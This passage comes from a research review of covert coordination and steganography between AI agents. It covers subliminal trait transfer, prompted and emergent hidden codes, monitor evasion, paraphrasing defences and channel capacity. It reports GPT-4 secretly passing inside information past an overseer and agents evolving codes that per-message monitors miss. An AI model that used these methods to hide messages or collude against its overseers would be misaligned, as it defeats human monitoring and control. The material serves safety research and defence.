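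Cloud and co-authors found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they had started from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, making it more like the teacher even on matters the data don't cover. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work that traced much of the effect to the few places in the data where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. In one model, raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087".

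Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the details of the training and on the prompt. They trained their student models with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect faded when the add-on was the wrong size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one setting, a student gave the wolf as its answer 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

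Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on two points. They did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model with 160 million parameters. And they found transfer between models with different starting weights, different training data and even different architectures, though it was much weaker. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student:

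| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians include only the runs that beat every comparison, so they overstate the typical gain, especially in the lower rows. A common origin isn't necessary, but it makes a very large difference.

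Other follow-ups report more kinds of transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a preference for dolphins passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18 when the text contradicted it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor (a hidden trigger for some behaviour) and of a tendency to hack in an agent task, though the effect is sensitive to the precise set-up. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reaches the first student in a chain of models fades slowly over later generations.

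A developer who trains several agents on one model's output could thus give them a common leaning that nobody chose and nobody could see in the data. In the wolf example, two students that each name the wolf half the time, independently of each other, would both name it about 25% of the time, compared with 0.8% for two models at the original 9%. But these studies measured the preferences of single students. They didn't test whether two students coordinate, and a shared preference for wolves is much less than a shared plan. The leaning is also fixed before the agents start work, so it can't convey information about anything that happens later.

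### What shared dispositions cannot do

Suppose one agent discovers which of K equally likely doors is unlocked, and a second agent has to choose a door without hearing from the first. Whatever the second agent does depends on its dispositions and on what it can see, and neither changes with the answer. If it picks door s with probability q(s), its chance of success is

Σ (1/K) · q(s) = 1/K,

because the probabilities q(s) add up to 1. With four doors the chance is 25%, and it is the same for identical twins as for complete strangers. Shared dispositions can align choices on what both agents already see. They cannot convey a fact that only one of them knows.

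*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tests this limit directly. One agent knows which of four network connections is malicious, and another has to block it. In one control, the researchers replaced the first agent's messages with the same standard reply for every connection. The second agent still had a public report and its memory of earlier rounds, but it chose correctly only 21% to 28% of the time, depending on which model had been its partner. Shared expectations can help agents settle on a code only if something that reaches the receiver varies with the secret.

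Steganography does not require text. A seller could reveal a private fact through an odd price, and a rival could learn to read it. The price is then a cover message, with limits on what it can carry, just as a sentence has. An act is steganography rather than tacit collusion if it depends on something that only the actor knows.

Copies also have trouble making different choices from each other. If two of them have to split a job and nothing distinguishes them, the shared tendencies that help them match will lead both to choose the same half. Numbered roles would solve this, because each copy could follow the same rule about which number does what. Repeated rounds can also solve it, since one agent can take whatever the other has left. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market between them with no direct means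 of communication.

The same reasoning sorts other tasks that colluding agents might face. These are illustrations, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Task | What the agents can see | Does one have to inform another? |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers keep prices high | Both see the prices | No |
| A reviewer approves flawed work by a copy of itself | Both see the work | No, if both lean towards leniency |
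| Several agents deliberately do badly on a test | Each recognises the test | No |
| Two copies split a job | Both see the job, but nothing tells them apart | Yes, unless they have roles or repeated rounds |
| Bidders let the firm with the lowest costs win | Each knows only its own costs | Yes |
| One agent shares a password it has found | Only the finder sees it | Yes |
| All agents act once one of them notices that monitoring is off | Only one agent notices | Yes, but one bit is enough |

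Agents have no use for a hidden code in the first three tasks, and being able to decode every message would not make a developer any safer. Sharing a password does require a channel, hidden or plain, that carries the whole password.

The last task combines the two. If every agent is already disposed to act in the same way once monitoring stops, they need only a signal to start, not a plan, and even a narrow channel can carry that signal. Agents that share more beforehand need to send less, so strong shared dispositions would make small hidden channels more dangerous.

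## Tests of whether models can hide messages on request

When a monitor reads everything the agents write, an agent needs a hidden code to pass on a fact that only it knows without being noticed. The most direct way to test whether models can use such a code is to tell them to. In the usual test, researchers give one model, the sender, an everyday request and a secret message to hide in its reply. They usually prescribe the code too. A second model, the receiver, gets the reply and the code and tries to recover the message. A third model, the monitor, sees only the request and the reply and judges whether the reply looks suspicious.

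The sender has to get a message to the receiver without alerting the monitor. A code that distorts the text too much alerts the monitor, while one that changes it very little may leave the receiver unable to detect the message.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2025

Motwani and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, first on separate skills and then on whole exchanges. GPT-4 could encode and decode text 92% of the time in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and 54% of the time in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. It could not carry out proper encryption by itself. It could construct valid couplings, the pairings of distributions behind perfectly secure steganography, for up to about ten options, but the most efficient kind for only two. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, far more than GPT-4 could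 handle. With a code interpreter, however, it could do both the encryption and the couplings.

In tests of complete exchanges, pairs of GPT-4 agents got a message past an overseer about 26% of the time. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk from the models of the time. They also found a sharp rise in ability with GPT-4 and called for continued testing.

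*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), by Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and co-authors, distinguished between hiding a message for someone else and hiding one's own reasoning. According to Karpov's summary in *NEST* (2026), models could pass some hidden messages when told to, but there was less evidence that they could encode their own reasoning, and in a toy maze the evidence was against it.

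### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

Karpov's own experiments pull the two skills apart. To test hiding alone, he gave models a sequence of numbers and an everyday question, and told them to answer the question in sentences whose first letters encoded the digits. He ran this on 34 models in more than ten thousand trials. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, did best:

| Digits to hide | Numbers encoded correctly | Whole sequence correct |
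|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 79% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

A text with ordinary first letters would match four digits about once in 100,000 tries, so luck doesn't explain these results. Most of the errors came from numbers with several digits. When every number had a single digit, Opus 4.5 encoded all the sequences of eight perfectly. But these sequences were more predictable than a real message would be. They rise in equal steps, and eight single digits in equal steps can only be a run such as 1 to 8, so the model only had to keep counting.

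The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received only the question and the answer. Its instructions listed patterns in the first letters of sentences as one sign of a hidden message, but it flagged only about 1% of Opus 4.5's single-digit texts.

Karpov then asked models to hide a calculation. He used four kinds of problem in addition to counting: multi-step arithmetic, long sums, equations and mazes. He considered two kinds of code, acrostics, which use the first letters of sentences, and formatting codes, such as extra spaces or invisible characters. In a preliminary test, the formatting codes failed with every model he tried them on, so the main experiment used only acrostics.

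He adjusted the difficulty so that each model solved nearly all the problems when it could write out its steps and few when it had to answer at once. A model that still got the answer right while writing about something else might then be working in code. For an attempt to count as a success, four things had to hold for the same problem:

- The model got the hidden problem right.
- The monitor noticed nothing.
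- The same model got the problem wrong when it had to answer at once.
- It also got the problem wrong after writing 400 full stops, which give a model extra computation but nowhere to put its working.

The last two conditions rule out answers that the model could have found without any hidden working. Five models, the strongest of them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each tried 50 problems of each kind, except that Karpov found no suitable mazes for two of them. No model succeeded more than 11% of the time on any task, and in most cases the success rate was zero.

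The measure left Opus 4.6 little room for success. The model solved at least 128 of its 150 problems after writing the full stops, so at most 22, or 15%, could have counted. That high score is odd, because Karpov had picked problems that the model failed without written steps. The gap also shrank when he reran the two arithmetic tasks without a table for turning digits into letters. The full stops then did better on 5 of 100 problems and the hidden code on 1. But the main finding does not depend on this comparison. Wherever a model solved a fair share of the hidden problems, the monitor caught it, and models that escaped the monitor did so by not working on the problem.

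This is more reassuring for developers who monitor reasoning than for those who monitor messages between agents. An agent telling another which file to open already has the answer and only has to hide it. Karpov also switched off the models' separate reasoning stage. An agent with that stage could do its calculation there and hide only the result, but anyone who reads its chain of thought could then see the calculation.

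### Whether the sender or the receiver fails

When a message doesn't get through, the usual test cannot show whether the sender failed to hide it or the receiver failed to find it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested for these two failures separately in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They had three lighter models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write 7,200 texts using six codes. Each text was meant to hide a phrase of up to 20 characters. The model that wrote the text then tried to recover the phrase, and a program that was given the phrase checked whether it could be extracted from the text.

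In 168 texts, about 7% of all the failures, the phrase was there but the receiver missed it. The rest remain unexplained because the program can only detect patterns its writers thought of.

The writers had in fact overlooked several. Some of the codes told the sender how to transform the phrase, for instance into ones and zeros, but not how to work the result into prose. Gemini often found ways of its own, such as alternating between words with even and odd numbers of letters. After Tailor and colleagues had noticed such patterns and added six of them to the program, it found phrases in another 706 texts, 675 of them Gemini's. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, since the added patterns produced no match in 1,500 texts that they checked against the wrong phrase. The additions changed the ranking of the models:

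| Model | Program found the phrase, first version | Program found the phrase, extended version | Model recovered the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.8% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.4% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 58.8% |

An auditor using the first version would have judged Gemini the least able of the three, although it was by far the most able.

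Gemini may have partly guessed some of the phrases it recovered. Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden phrase in 58 texts and gave them back to Gemini. It returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only 4 times. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was clearly reading something in the text, but it may also have been correcting what looked like spelling mistakes. It could not correct errors in a random password this way, so a password would probably be harder to send than an ordinary phrase.

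The program is given the secret phrase in advance, which no monitor would have, so Tailor and colleagues used a model as the monitor. It scored each text for suspiciousness from 0 to 10. Gemini's texts that encoded ones and zeros as even and odd word lengths scored higher than an ordinary reply in 98% of comparisons (counting ties as half), so a monitor would have little trouble detecting them. Texts that used the first letters of words instead scored higher in only 72%.

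Simpler codes did much better. In a separate set of tests, the sender had to choose between two near-synonyms at four points in its reply. These choices convey four bits, or one of 16 possible messages, which is more than enough for a signal to start. Gemini hid and recovered all 400 messages. Acting as its own monitor, it rated the replies with hidden messages as more normal than ordinary replies, with average scores of 0.47 and 2.47 (lower is more normal). The comparison is loose, because the ordinary replies answered a different mix of requests. If the difference is real, a monitor could look for text that is too bland.

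### Codes that nobody has agreed on

Real agents would have to agree on a code themselves, so a test that prescribes one leaves out part of the problem. The October 2026 study of messages in pictures did not prescribe a code. Clubic's *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* gives the fullest account of the study. Bryan Chan and three other researchers gave 50 short phrases in 15 languages to Claude Fable 5.1 and told it to hide each in an ordinary-looking picture. A second session of Fable got a screenshot and had to decide whether it contained a message and, if so, what the message was.

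| Sender | Receiver | Messages recovered, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42 |

Fable had no key, so it wrote a program to measure every object in the picture and then looked for a single rule that explained the measurements. In 33 of Fable's pictures, the height of a building or star stood for a letter. Astra never used height and often chose Morse code. According to the Austrian newspaper Heute, neither model invented a new kind of code.

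Neither account mentions a separate monitor, so the study measured whether models could read the messages, not whether an overseer would notice them. The receiver knew that a picture might contain a message. Without that hint, models may not look. Clubic cites a Gizmodo report that a user had to ask very leading questions before Fable and Astra found the sentence in the stars. The researchers themselves had trouble spotting the messages, though they add that the decoding is obvious to anyone who watches the models' tool calls.

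If a stranger can work out a code, so can a monitor that looks for one. These pictures would therefore get past a monitor that isn't checking for hidden messages, but they lack the protection of a secret key. The accuracy of a monitor that is checking would depend partly on how often it wrongly flagged innocent pictures.

Two copies of one model might avoid this problem if their shared weights worked as a secret that no other model had. So far, there is little evidence of this. Astra read Fable's pictures at least as well as Fable did, though its lead of five out of 50 pictures could be due to chance. In Motwani and colleagues' tests, two copies of GPT-4 agreed on a simple code 56% of the time, but on a complex one only 16%.

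Tailor and colleagues tested 158 texts that hid phrases in even and odd word lengths, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 of the phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. The other two models seem to have failed mostly because they didn't know the method, so the gap is weak evidence of a private language. On a sample of 72 texts covering all six of the added patterns, Claude recovered 5 phrases without instructions for reading the hidden symbols and 57 with them.

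Researchers have also directly tested whether a model's weights can serve as a shared secret, using models from 2025. When they supplied a key, models from other companies decoded messages by OpenAI's o3-mini as well as o3-mini did. When the sender had to make up its own key by naming a bird species in Latin, GPT-4.1 had some advantage with its own messages, decoding about half of them while other models decoded fewer. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on phrases that mentioned one particular species, no other model could decode its messages. Training can thus plant a secret that ordinary weights don't provide, though the developer could still recover it by querying the same model.

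### Willingness, training and stronger monitors

A high score in such a test shows that a model can hide messages when told to, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may be unwilling rather than unable. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero in Karpov's preliminary test because it refused, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 55% of the counting trials. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused and then encoded part of the sequence anyway.

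A model's refusal to hide messages for a researcher is weak evidence of what it would do in pursuit of its own goal. Among these studies, a case study by Motwani and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model is inclined to hide messages. GPT-4 played an investment adviser that had inside information, instructions not to share it, and an overseer reading its replies. It followed the instructions until the researchers gave it knowledge that the client also had but, as far as it knew, the overseer did not. It then used that knowledge as a code to pass the inside information to the client. Because the researchers supplied both the temptation and the means, the case shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Testing whether agents form codes without instruction requires a different kind of experiment.

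Prompting may also fail to bring out all that a model can do. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Tinuade and SCho, 2025) reports that open models can learn to hide messages through training. Its project page gives an improvement of about 20% for three-bit messages and a smaller one in other cases. This gain is modest, but it comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with the even older GPT-3.5 Turbo as monitor, so it is not an upper bound on what a current model could learn. Karpov says that stronger evidence that models can't hide messages would require training experiments.

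The monitors in these studies were also weaker than a determined developer could make them. Those used by Karpov and by Tailor and colleagues judged one text at a time. Karpov gave his monitor a list of warning signs that covered the codes he tested, but Tailor and colleagues told theirs only to look for anything unusual or suspicious. A developer could also run programs that check for common codes, or pool many texts by the same agent to expose a slight bias.

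### Why the success rates differ

The headline figures range from near zero to almost 90%, largely because researchers count different things as success.

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 | The agents coordinate through a hidden message and the overseer misses it | about 26% |
| Karpov and colleagues, prompted models | The receiver gets a 24-bit message and the monitor misses it | up to 65% |
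| Karpov, counting | The text encodes every digit (four digits, best model) | 54% |
| Karpov, hidden reasoning | The model solves the problem unnoticed, and could not have solved it without written steps | at most 11% |
| Tailor and colleagues, six codes | The receiver names the phrase | 67% |
| Pictures | The receiver names the phrase | 78% to 88% |

Karpov's 11% is for encoded reasoning under monitoring, while the 88% for pictures is for passing on a finished phrase with no monitor present, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Message length also matters, because 24 bits can distinguish about 17 million messages and four bits can distinguish only 16.

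The 67% figure includes texts that hide very little. GPT-5.4-mini recovered the phrase from 330 of the 400 Base64 texts, and in 329 of the 400 the program found the coded string itself in the reply. A person might not be able to read such a string but would certainly see it. By the usual definition, this is closer to sending a visible cipher than to steganography. It counts as a success only because Tailor and colleagues scored suspicion separately.

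The number that matters for undetected coordination is the share of messages that the receiver recovers and the monitor misses. The studies by Motwani and colleagues and by Karpov and colleagues (2025) come closest to reporting it. This share depends on how many innocent texts the monitor flags. A monitor that flagged every text would reduce the share to zero but would be unusable for developers.

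## Experiments in which agents form a hidden code

In a few experiments, researchers give two models a reason to pass on a secret, don't tell them how to do it, and see whether they develop a code.

### Pressure from training

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and co-authors, 2024, published in 2025) was the first paper to argue that optimisation pressure alone can lead language models to collude through steganography. Its experiments rewarded models for passing on information and penalised messages in which a monitor noticed that information, so hiding it became a good way to score even though the reward did not require hidden messages.

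They applied this pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it repeats whatever earned a reward. The other left the weights unchanged and instead, as Dineen and colleagues summarise it, had separate learner models read batches of labelled results and rewrite the acting agents' instructions.

Mathew and co-authors also tested two countermeasures: a monitor that looked for hidden content, and a model that paraphrased each message before the receiver saw it. They report that the codes could withstand both. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, cites their finding that when the codes had been optimised against a paraphraser, the receiver still read a one-bit message correctly more than 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so each message carried at least half a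 bit.

Later work suggests that this skill is easy to train. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, rewarded a mid-sized open model for hiding numbers in its answers and cut the reward when a monitor found the text suspicious. Given a code, the model hid the numbers almost perfectly after about a hundred training steps, and it also learned quickly when it had to design its own. Hiding a calculation was much harder. After 760 steps, the model encoded only 69% of the intermediate results correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

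The exception was a packing puzzle, whose answer consists largely of arbitrary choices. With this as the visible task, the model learned to hide the calculation within about twenty steps. A much larger model did so even when it was rewarded only for the final answer, not for using the code described in the prompt.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports a related effect in single models, which learned to encode their reasoning when training penalised certain strings in it. Schulz and colleagues point out that the encoded text was still legible as reasoning, so it was closer to a substitute vocabulary than to a message hidden in innocent prose.

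### A code learned from one bit of feedback

In all these cases, somebody ran an optimisation process with a reward that happened to favour hiding. Dineen and colleagues used no such process. Their agents kept the same weights and instructions throughout, and their behaviour could change only through what they remembered of earlier rounds.

In the simpler of the two games, the sender sees a secret number from 0 to 3 and a short inspection report that never changes. The sender picks one of four ready-made summaries of the report, all with the same meaning. The receiver sees the summary and picks a number. Both agents then learn only whether the team scored. The instructions tell the sender to keep the number confidential. They also tell both agents to maximise the team's score, but don't mention that the score depends on the receiver naming the secret number.

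A code can develop from this as the agents record which choices worked. Suppose the secret is 2, the sender picks a certain sentence, and the receiver happens to guess 2, so the team scores. The sender records that the sentence worked for 2, and the receiver records that 2 was the right response to it, so each has a reason to repeat its choice. After a failure, the receiver has reason to try another number next time.

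Dineen and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. After 24 rounds, pairs of Sol agents recovered the secret 95% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Six of the nine pairings of models did better than chance. Success also depended on which model took which role. Sol could learn to read messages from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when they swapped roles, Sonnet gave the same guess on every final test.

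This doesn't take exceptional intelligence. Dineen and colleagues calculated that if the sender sticks to one code, a receiver that merely crosses out failed guesses will average 71% after eight rounds and 99% after 24. Surprisingly, both agents settled into the routine even though neither was instructed to and one was instructed to keep the secret.

Further tests showed that the code depended on memory and feedback. In twenty matched games, Sol pairs with intact memories reached 94.7% accuracy. Clearing the sender's memory throughout cut this to 38.8%, and clearing the receiver's cut it to 24.7%. In another test, the researchers split each game into two copies after eight rounds, when accuracy was 53.8%. The copies that kept receiving scores finished at 87.5%, and those without scores finished at 58.1%.

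### Free writing under a monitor

The second game is closer to real work. Only the first agent, a security investigator, knows which of four network connections a customer's agent should block. The investigator must keep this confidential and write a one-sentence summary of a public report that doesn't mention the connections. The team scores if the customer's agent blocks the right connection.

A program first rejects any update that contains digits or words from a long list of suspicious terms. Then another copy of Sol, acting as a monitor, reads the update with instructions to block disclosures, codes and unsupported claims. The investigator sees which connection the customer's agent blocked, so it gets somewhat more than one bit of feedback. The customer's agent learns only whether it was right.

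This game is harder to learn than the first because the investigator can write a vast number of sentences. If it worded every update at random, a receiver that learned each wording separately would still be guessing after 24 rounds. So the investigator has to reuse a few wordings or follow a pattern that the receiver can recognise.

Each of five models played the investigator in ten games of 60 rounds, always with Sol as the receiver:

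| Investigator | Final accuracy | Final updates that passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Sol and Terra succeeded in all ten games and Opus in three. Sonnet scored below chance because the checks blocked nearly all its final updates, and each blocked update counted as a failure. Most of Luna's updates passed the checks, but the receiver could not get any usable information from them. Tailor and colleagues found in their tests that failing to recover a message does not prove that the text contained none. Here, though, the problem more likely lay with the sender, because the same receiver read Sol's and Terra's updates almost perfectly.

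The updates could differ very little. In one game, the updates for two of the connections differed mainly in how they said a team was working on the problem. When Dineen and colleagues replaced an update with one Sol had written for a different connection, the receiver blocked that other connection in all 160 trials. Without its memory of earlier rounds, the receiver got only 26% of Sol's original updates right. Memory of just the last eight rounds brought it back to 96%.

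Some of the 320 final updates from Sol and Terra were not faithful summaries. Four spelled out the name of the connection in the first letters of their opening words, and many others added a detail that the report didn't support, such as that someone was already reviewing the logs. Excluding all of these left 228 updates. The receiver read 220 of them correctly with its memory and 63 without it, so the code did not depend on the spelled-out names or unsupported details.

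The monitor judged one update at a time. It saw the report and the proposed sentence, but not the earlier updates, the receiver's choices, the scores or the investigator's reasoning, so it lacked the information that made the updates readable. An overseer with full logs would be much better placed to decode them, because the receiver's memory contains only messages, its own choices and their outcomes, all of which a developer who runs both agents can record. In the simpler game, a small program that used only the receiver's past successes decoded 61% of Sonnet's final sentences, compared with 65% for the receiver.

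The conversation history thus serves as the key to the code. It protects the code from a monitor that reads messages one at a time, or from an organisation that sees only its own side of the exchange. Dineen and colleagues did not test a monitor that had the history.

Another experiment suggests how much examining several messages together could help a monitor. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) built a sender that generates up to 16 ordinary replies and sends one that matches a private bit. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a leaking sender as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. A monitor that knew the selection rule scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on sets of 16, while general-purpose monitors stayed near 0.5. A version of the sender that kept the overall distribution of messages unchanged held even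 the informed monitor to 0.54.

### What agents agree on before they start

Some codes need no learning, because both agents already expect the same one. Dineen and colleagues asked Sol to match the numbers 1 to 4 with four sentences about the weather. Senders and receivers, asked separately, both preferred the order from clear sky to thunderstorm. When the sender followed that order, a new receiver got every answer right before the first round. When the sender used a conflicting order, the receiver got every answer wrong, though feedback had corrected this by round eight.

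Such agreement extends to larger sets. Given 64 sentences that differed only in a meaningless string of letters, two Sol agents matched 91% of the time before receiving any feedback. Alphabetical order would have given them a common rule. When the sender wrote its own weather descriptions for 16 values, the receiver initially got 59% right, compared with 6% expected from guessing. The agents were allowed to signal and no monitor was reading, so these tests show how well agents can coordinate through shared expectations, but not whether they would do so to break a rule.

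*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) added a demand for secrecy. A sender describes two words, and an isolated copy of the same model, with no history or feedback, has to work out which is the target. A pair of words counts as a success only if the receiver is right both when the first word is the target and when the second is, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With no restrictions, the seven models tested succeeded on 69% to 100% of the pairs, often by labelling the target. The researchers then told the senders to conceal the signal and counted every detected signal as a failure. Six models fell to between 5% and 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92%.

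The inspector in that study was a small model that looked only for signals a casual reader would recognise. In Shirnin and Kudelya's printed example, the first letters of the description spell "target", a pattern that a dedicated check would find immediately. The models also coordinated better with copies of themselves than with other models.

A developer can use another copy of the model to read a code that rests on shared expectations. But a fresh copy could not simply have read the codes in the security game, because accuracy started at chance and a Sol receiver without the history was still near chance at the end.

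Memory seems to matter at least as much as the number of possible signals. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to invent a code for eight objects, and showed both agents the right answer after every round. In the most reliable set-up, the agents kept private notebooks, had 25 possible signals, and reached 87% accuracy. Agents that saw only the last 20 rounds did worse when there were many possible signals, because they could not keep track of them all. Sol did better with less information, but it had only four secrets to tell apart.

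### Rewording the messages

Paraphrasing can disrupt a code that depends on wording. Dineen and colleagues had a separate copy of Sol read the report and the update, then rewrite the update in its own words. This cut the receiver's accuracy on the final updates of the ten Sol games from 98.8% to 45%. Some of the remaining accuracy could have come from factual changes that accompanied the code. The researchers judged that in 28 of the 160 pairs of updates and rewrites, both versions stated the same facts and nothing unsupported. The receiver got 12 of those 28 right.

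The outcome changed when the rewording began in the first round. In three new games, the agents learned more slowly but finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% in three matching games without rewording. Nobody had told them about the paraphraser. Because the paraphraser's output depends on its input, some differences between the original updates survive in the rewrites, and feedback reinforces those differences.

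Some of those differences were factual. The paraphraser often changed a statement that logs were available for review into one that somebody was already reviewing them. The researchers counted only ten of the 48 final updates in these games where both versions kept to the report and stated the same facts. The receiver got nine of these ten right with its memory and two without it. Three games are a small sample, but the result agrees with what Mathew and co-authors found by a different method, that rewording harms an existing code much more than one that forms while messages are being reworded.

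### How much such a code can carry

If there are K equally likely secrets, the receiver is right with probability a and its errors spread evenly over the other options, then each message carries

I = log₂ K − H(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(K − 1) bits,

where H(a) = −a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a). The first term is what a perfect receiver would learn. The other two subtract the uncertainty about whether the receiver is right and, if it is wrong, about which answer was correct. For four secrets and 98.8% accuracy,

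I = 2 − 0.09 − 0.02 ≈ 1.9 bits.

A plan of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, would then take about 530 updates, on top of the 60 rounds of learning. Accuracy averaged 83% in the three games with rewording from the start. At that accuracy, an update carries about 1.1 bits and the plan takes about 920 updates. When the rewording begins only after the agents have learned their code, an update carries about 0.14 bits and the plan takes about 7,400 updates.

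The formula can overstate capacity when accuracy is low. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) warns that estimates based on accuracy alone give a small positive capacity even for a channel that carries nothing. The error is cruder for Sonnet, whose 3.8% accuracy gives 0.24 bits per update, as if the receiver had knowingly avoided the right answer, when in fact the updates never arrived. A proper estimate would use the full table of secrets and guesses.

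The rates matter more for some harms than for others:

| What one agent has to send | Bits | Updates without rewording | Updates with rewording from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 | 1 | a few |
| A six-digit code | 20 | 11 | 19 |
| A random password of 12 characters (64 possible symbols) | 72 | 39 | 67 |
| An encryption key | 256 | 136 | 236 |
| A plan of 125 characters | 1,000 | 530 | 920 |
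| A program of 10 kilobytes | 80,000 | 42,500 | 73,700 |

The last two columns assume that the agents also correct errors as efficiently as possible, so real agents would need more.

A single yes or no can reveal a diagnosis or trigger agents that are waiting for a signal. In Denamganaï's simulated market, where the researchers supplied the code, one bit an hour let one seller tell another whether to keep or lower its price. Two agents that exchange updates every day could send each other passwords and keys hidden in them.

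Joint work on a hard technical problem would take a very large number of coded updates. If each of the 70,000 messages and files on the July 2026 board had held just 1,000 bits of useful content, sending that content would have taken about 37 million coded updates.

An update could carry more than 1.9 bits if there were more secrets to choose from. Four secrets limit it to 2 bits, but a sentence of 12 to 20 words has room for many more. In the test with 64 strings of letters, final accuracy was 96.9%, or about 5.6 bits per message. At that rate, the 1,000-bit plan would take only about 180 messages, but that code used a fixed list that both agents could see. Rewording does not set a fixed limit. Denamganaï cites Roger and Greenblatt, who found that it held the codes they built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Dineen and colleagues' updates are roughly 110 characters long, so the 1.1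 bits that survived rewording amount to about 10 bits per kilobyte. The comparison is loose, because changed facts carried some of those bits.

### What the designs leave open

The agents in the security game had an unusually strong reason to disclose the secret. The public report contained no clue about the malicious connection, so leaking the secret was the only way to score above 25%. Many real tasks reward agents for work they can do without breaking a rule, and in those tasks agents would have less reason to form a code.

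Success also depended on the set-up. In an earlier version with a confidentiality instruction, only two of twenty pairs of Sol agents formed a code that met the researchers' criterion, which was accuracy of at least 75% and a large drop in the control tests. All seven pairs met it in a version that allowed the sender to signal. The two versions also differed in the report, the monitor and the sender's feedback, so the gap can't be attributed to the instruction alone. But it does show that Sol's success rate in the final version, ten out of ten, doesn't hold across set-ups.

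The set of secrets was small, and both agents knew it in advance. There are 24 ways to match four secrets with four sentences, which is 4.6 bits of uncertainty. This rises to 44 bits for 16 secrets and 296 bits for 64. A receiver that gets one bit of feedback per round therefore needs, on average, at least that many rounds to learn an arbitrary code from a sender that never changes it. Dineen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When the sender used an unfamiliar order, receivers reached 69% with 16 sentences after 24 rounds, but only 3% with 64. Agents avoid this limit only if they begin with a shared order. To send a plan, they would also have to agree on how a series of choices among four options spells out a text, which nobody tested.

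The agents received immediate, correct feedback after every round. When the researchers replaced the true scores in the simpler game with scores drawn at random from earlier rounds, Sol's accuracy in reading Sonnet fell from 53% to 24%. In ordinary work, an agent may learn only days later that a project went well, and the success may have little to do with how a colleague worded one sentence. It is unknown how delayed and noisy feedback can be before it prevents a code from forming.

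Finally, each code worked only for the pair of agents that developed it. In the free-writing games that permitted signalling, a receiver given the memory from a different game got about 20% of the messages right, which is no better than guessing. To share a code, a large group of agents would need either many separate rounds of learning or a common memory, which is a channel that a developer could inspect. By contrast, the agents on the July 2026 message board wrote in English and could understand one another immediately.

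## Experiments in which agents collude in plain view

Dineen and colleagues' agents needed a code because a monitor would have blocked any plain disclosure. Other researchers have given agents a channel where they could collude in plain language, and checked whether they did. Some researchers instructed the agents to collude and others did not, which greatly affects what the results mean.

### Agents with instructions to collude

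Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, built teams of agents that share a job, such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software tasks or arranging patient transfers between hospitals. The agents talk for several rounds and then choose their actions. Because each task has an explicit score, the researchers can work out how far each agent fell short of its best. They call this shortfall regret:

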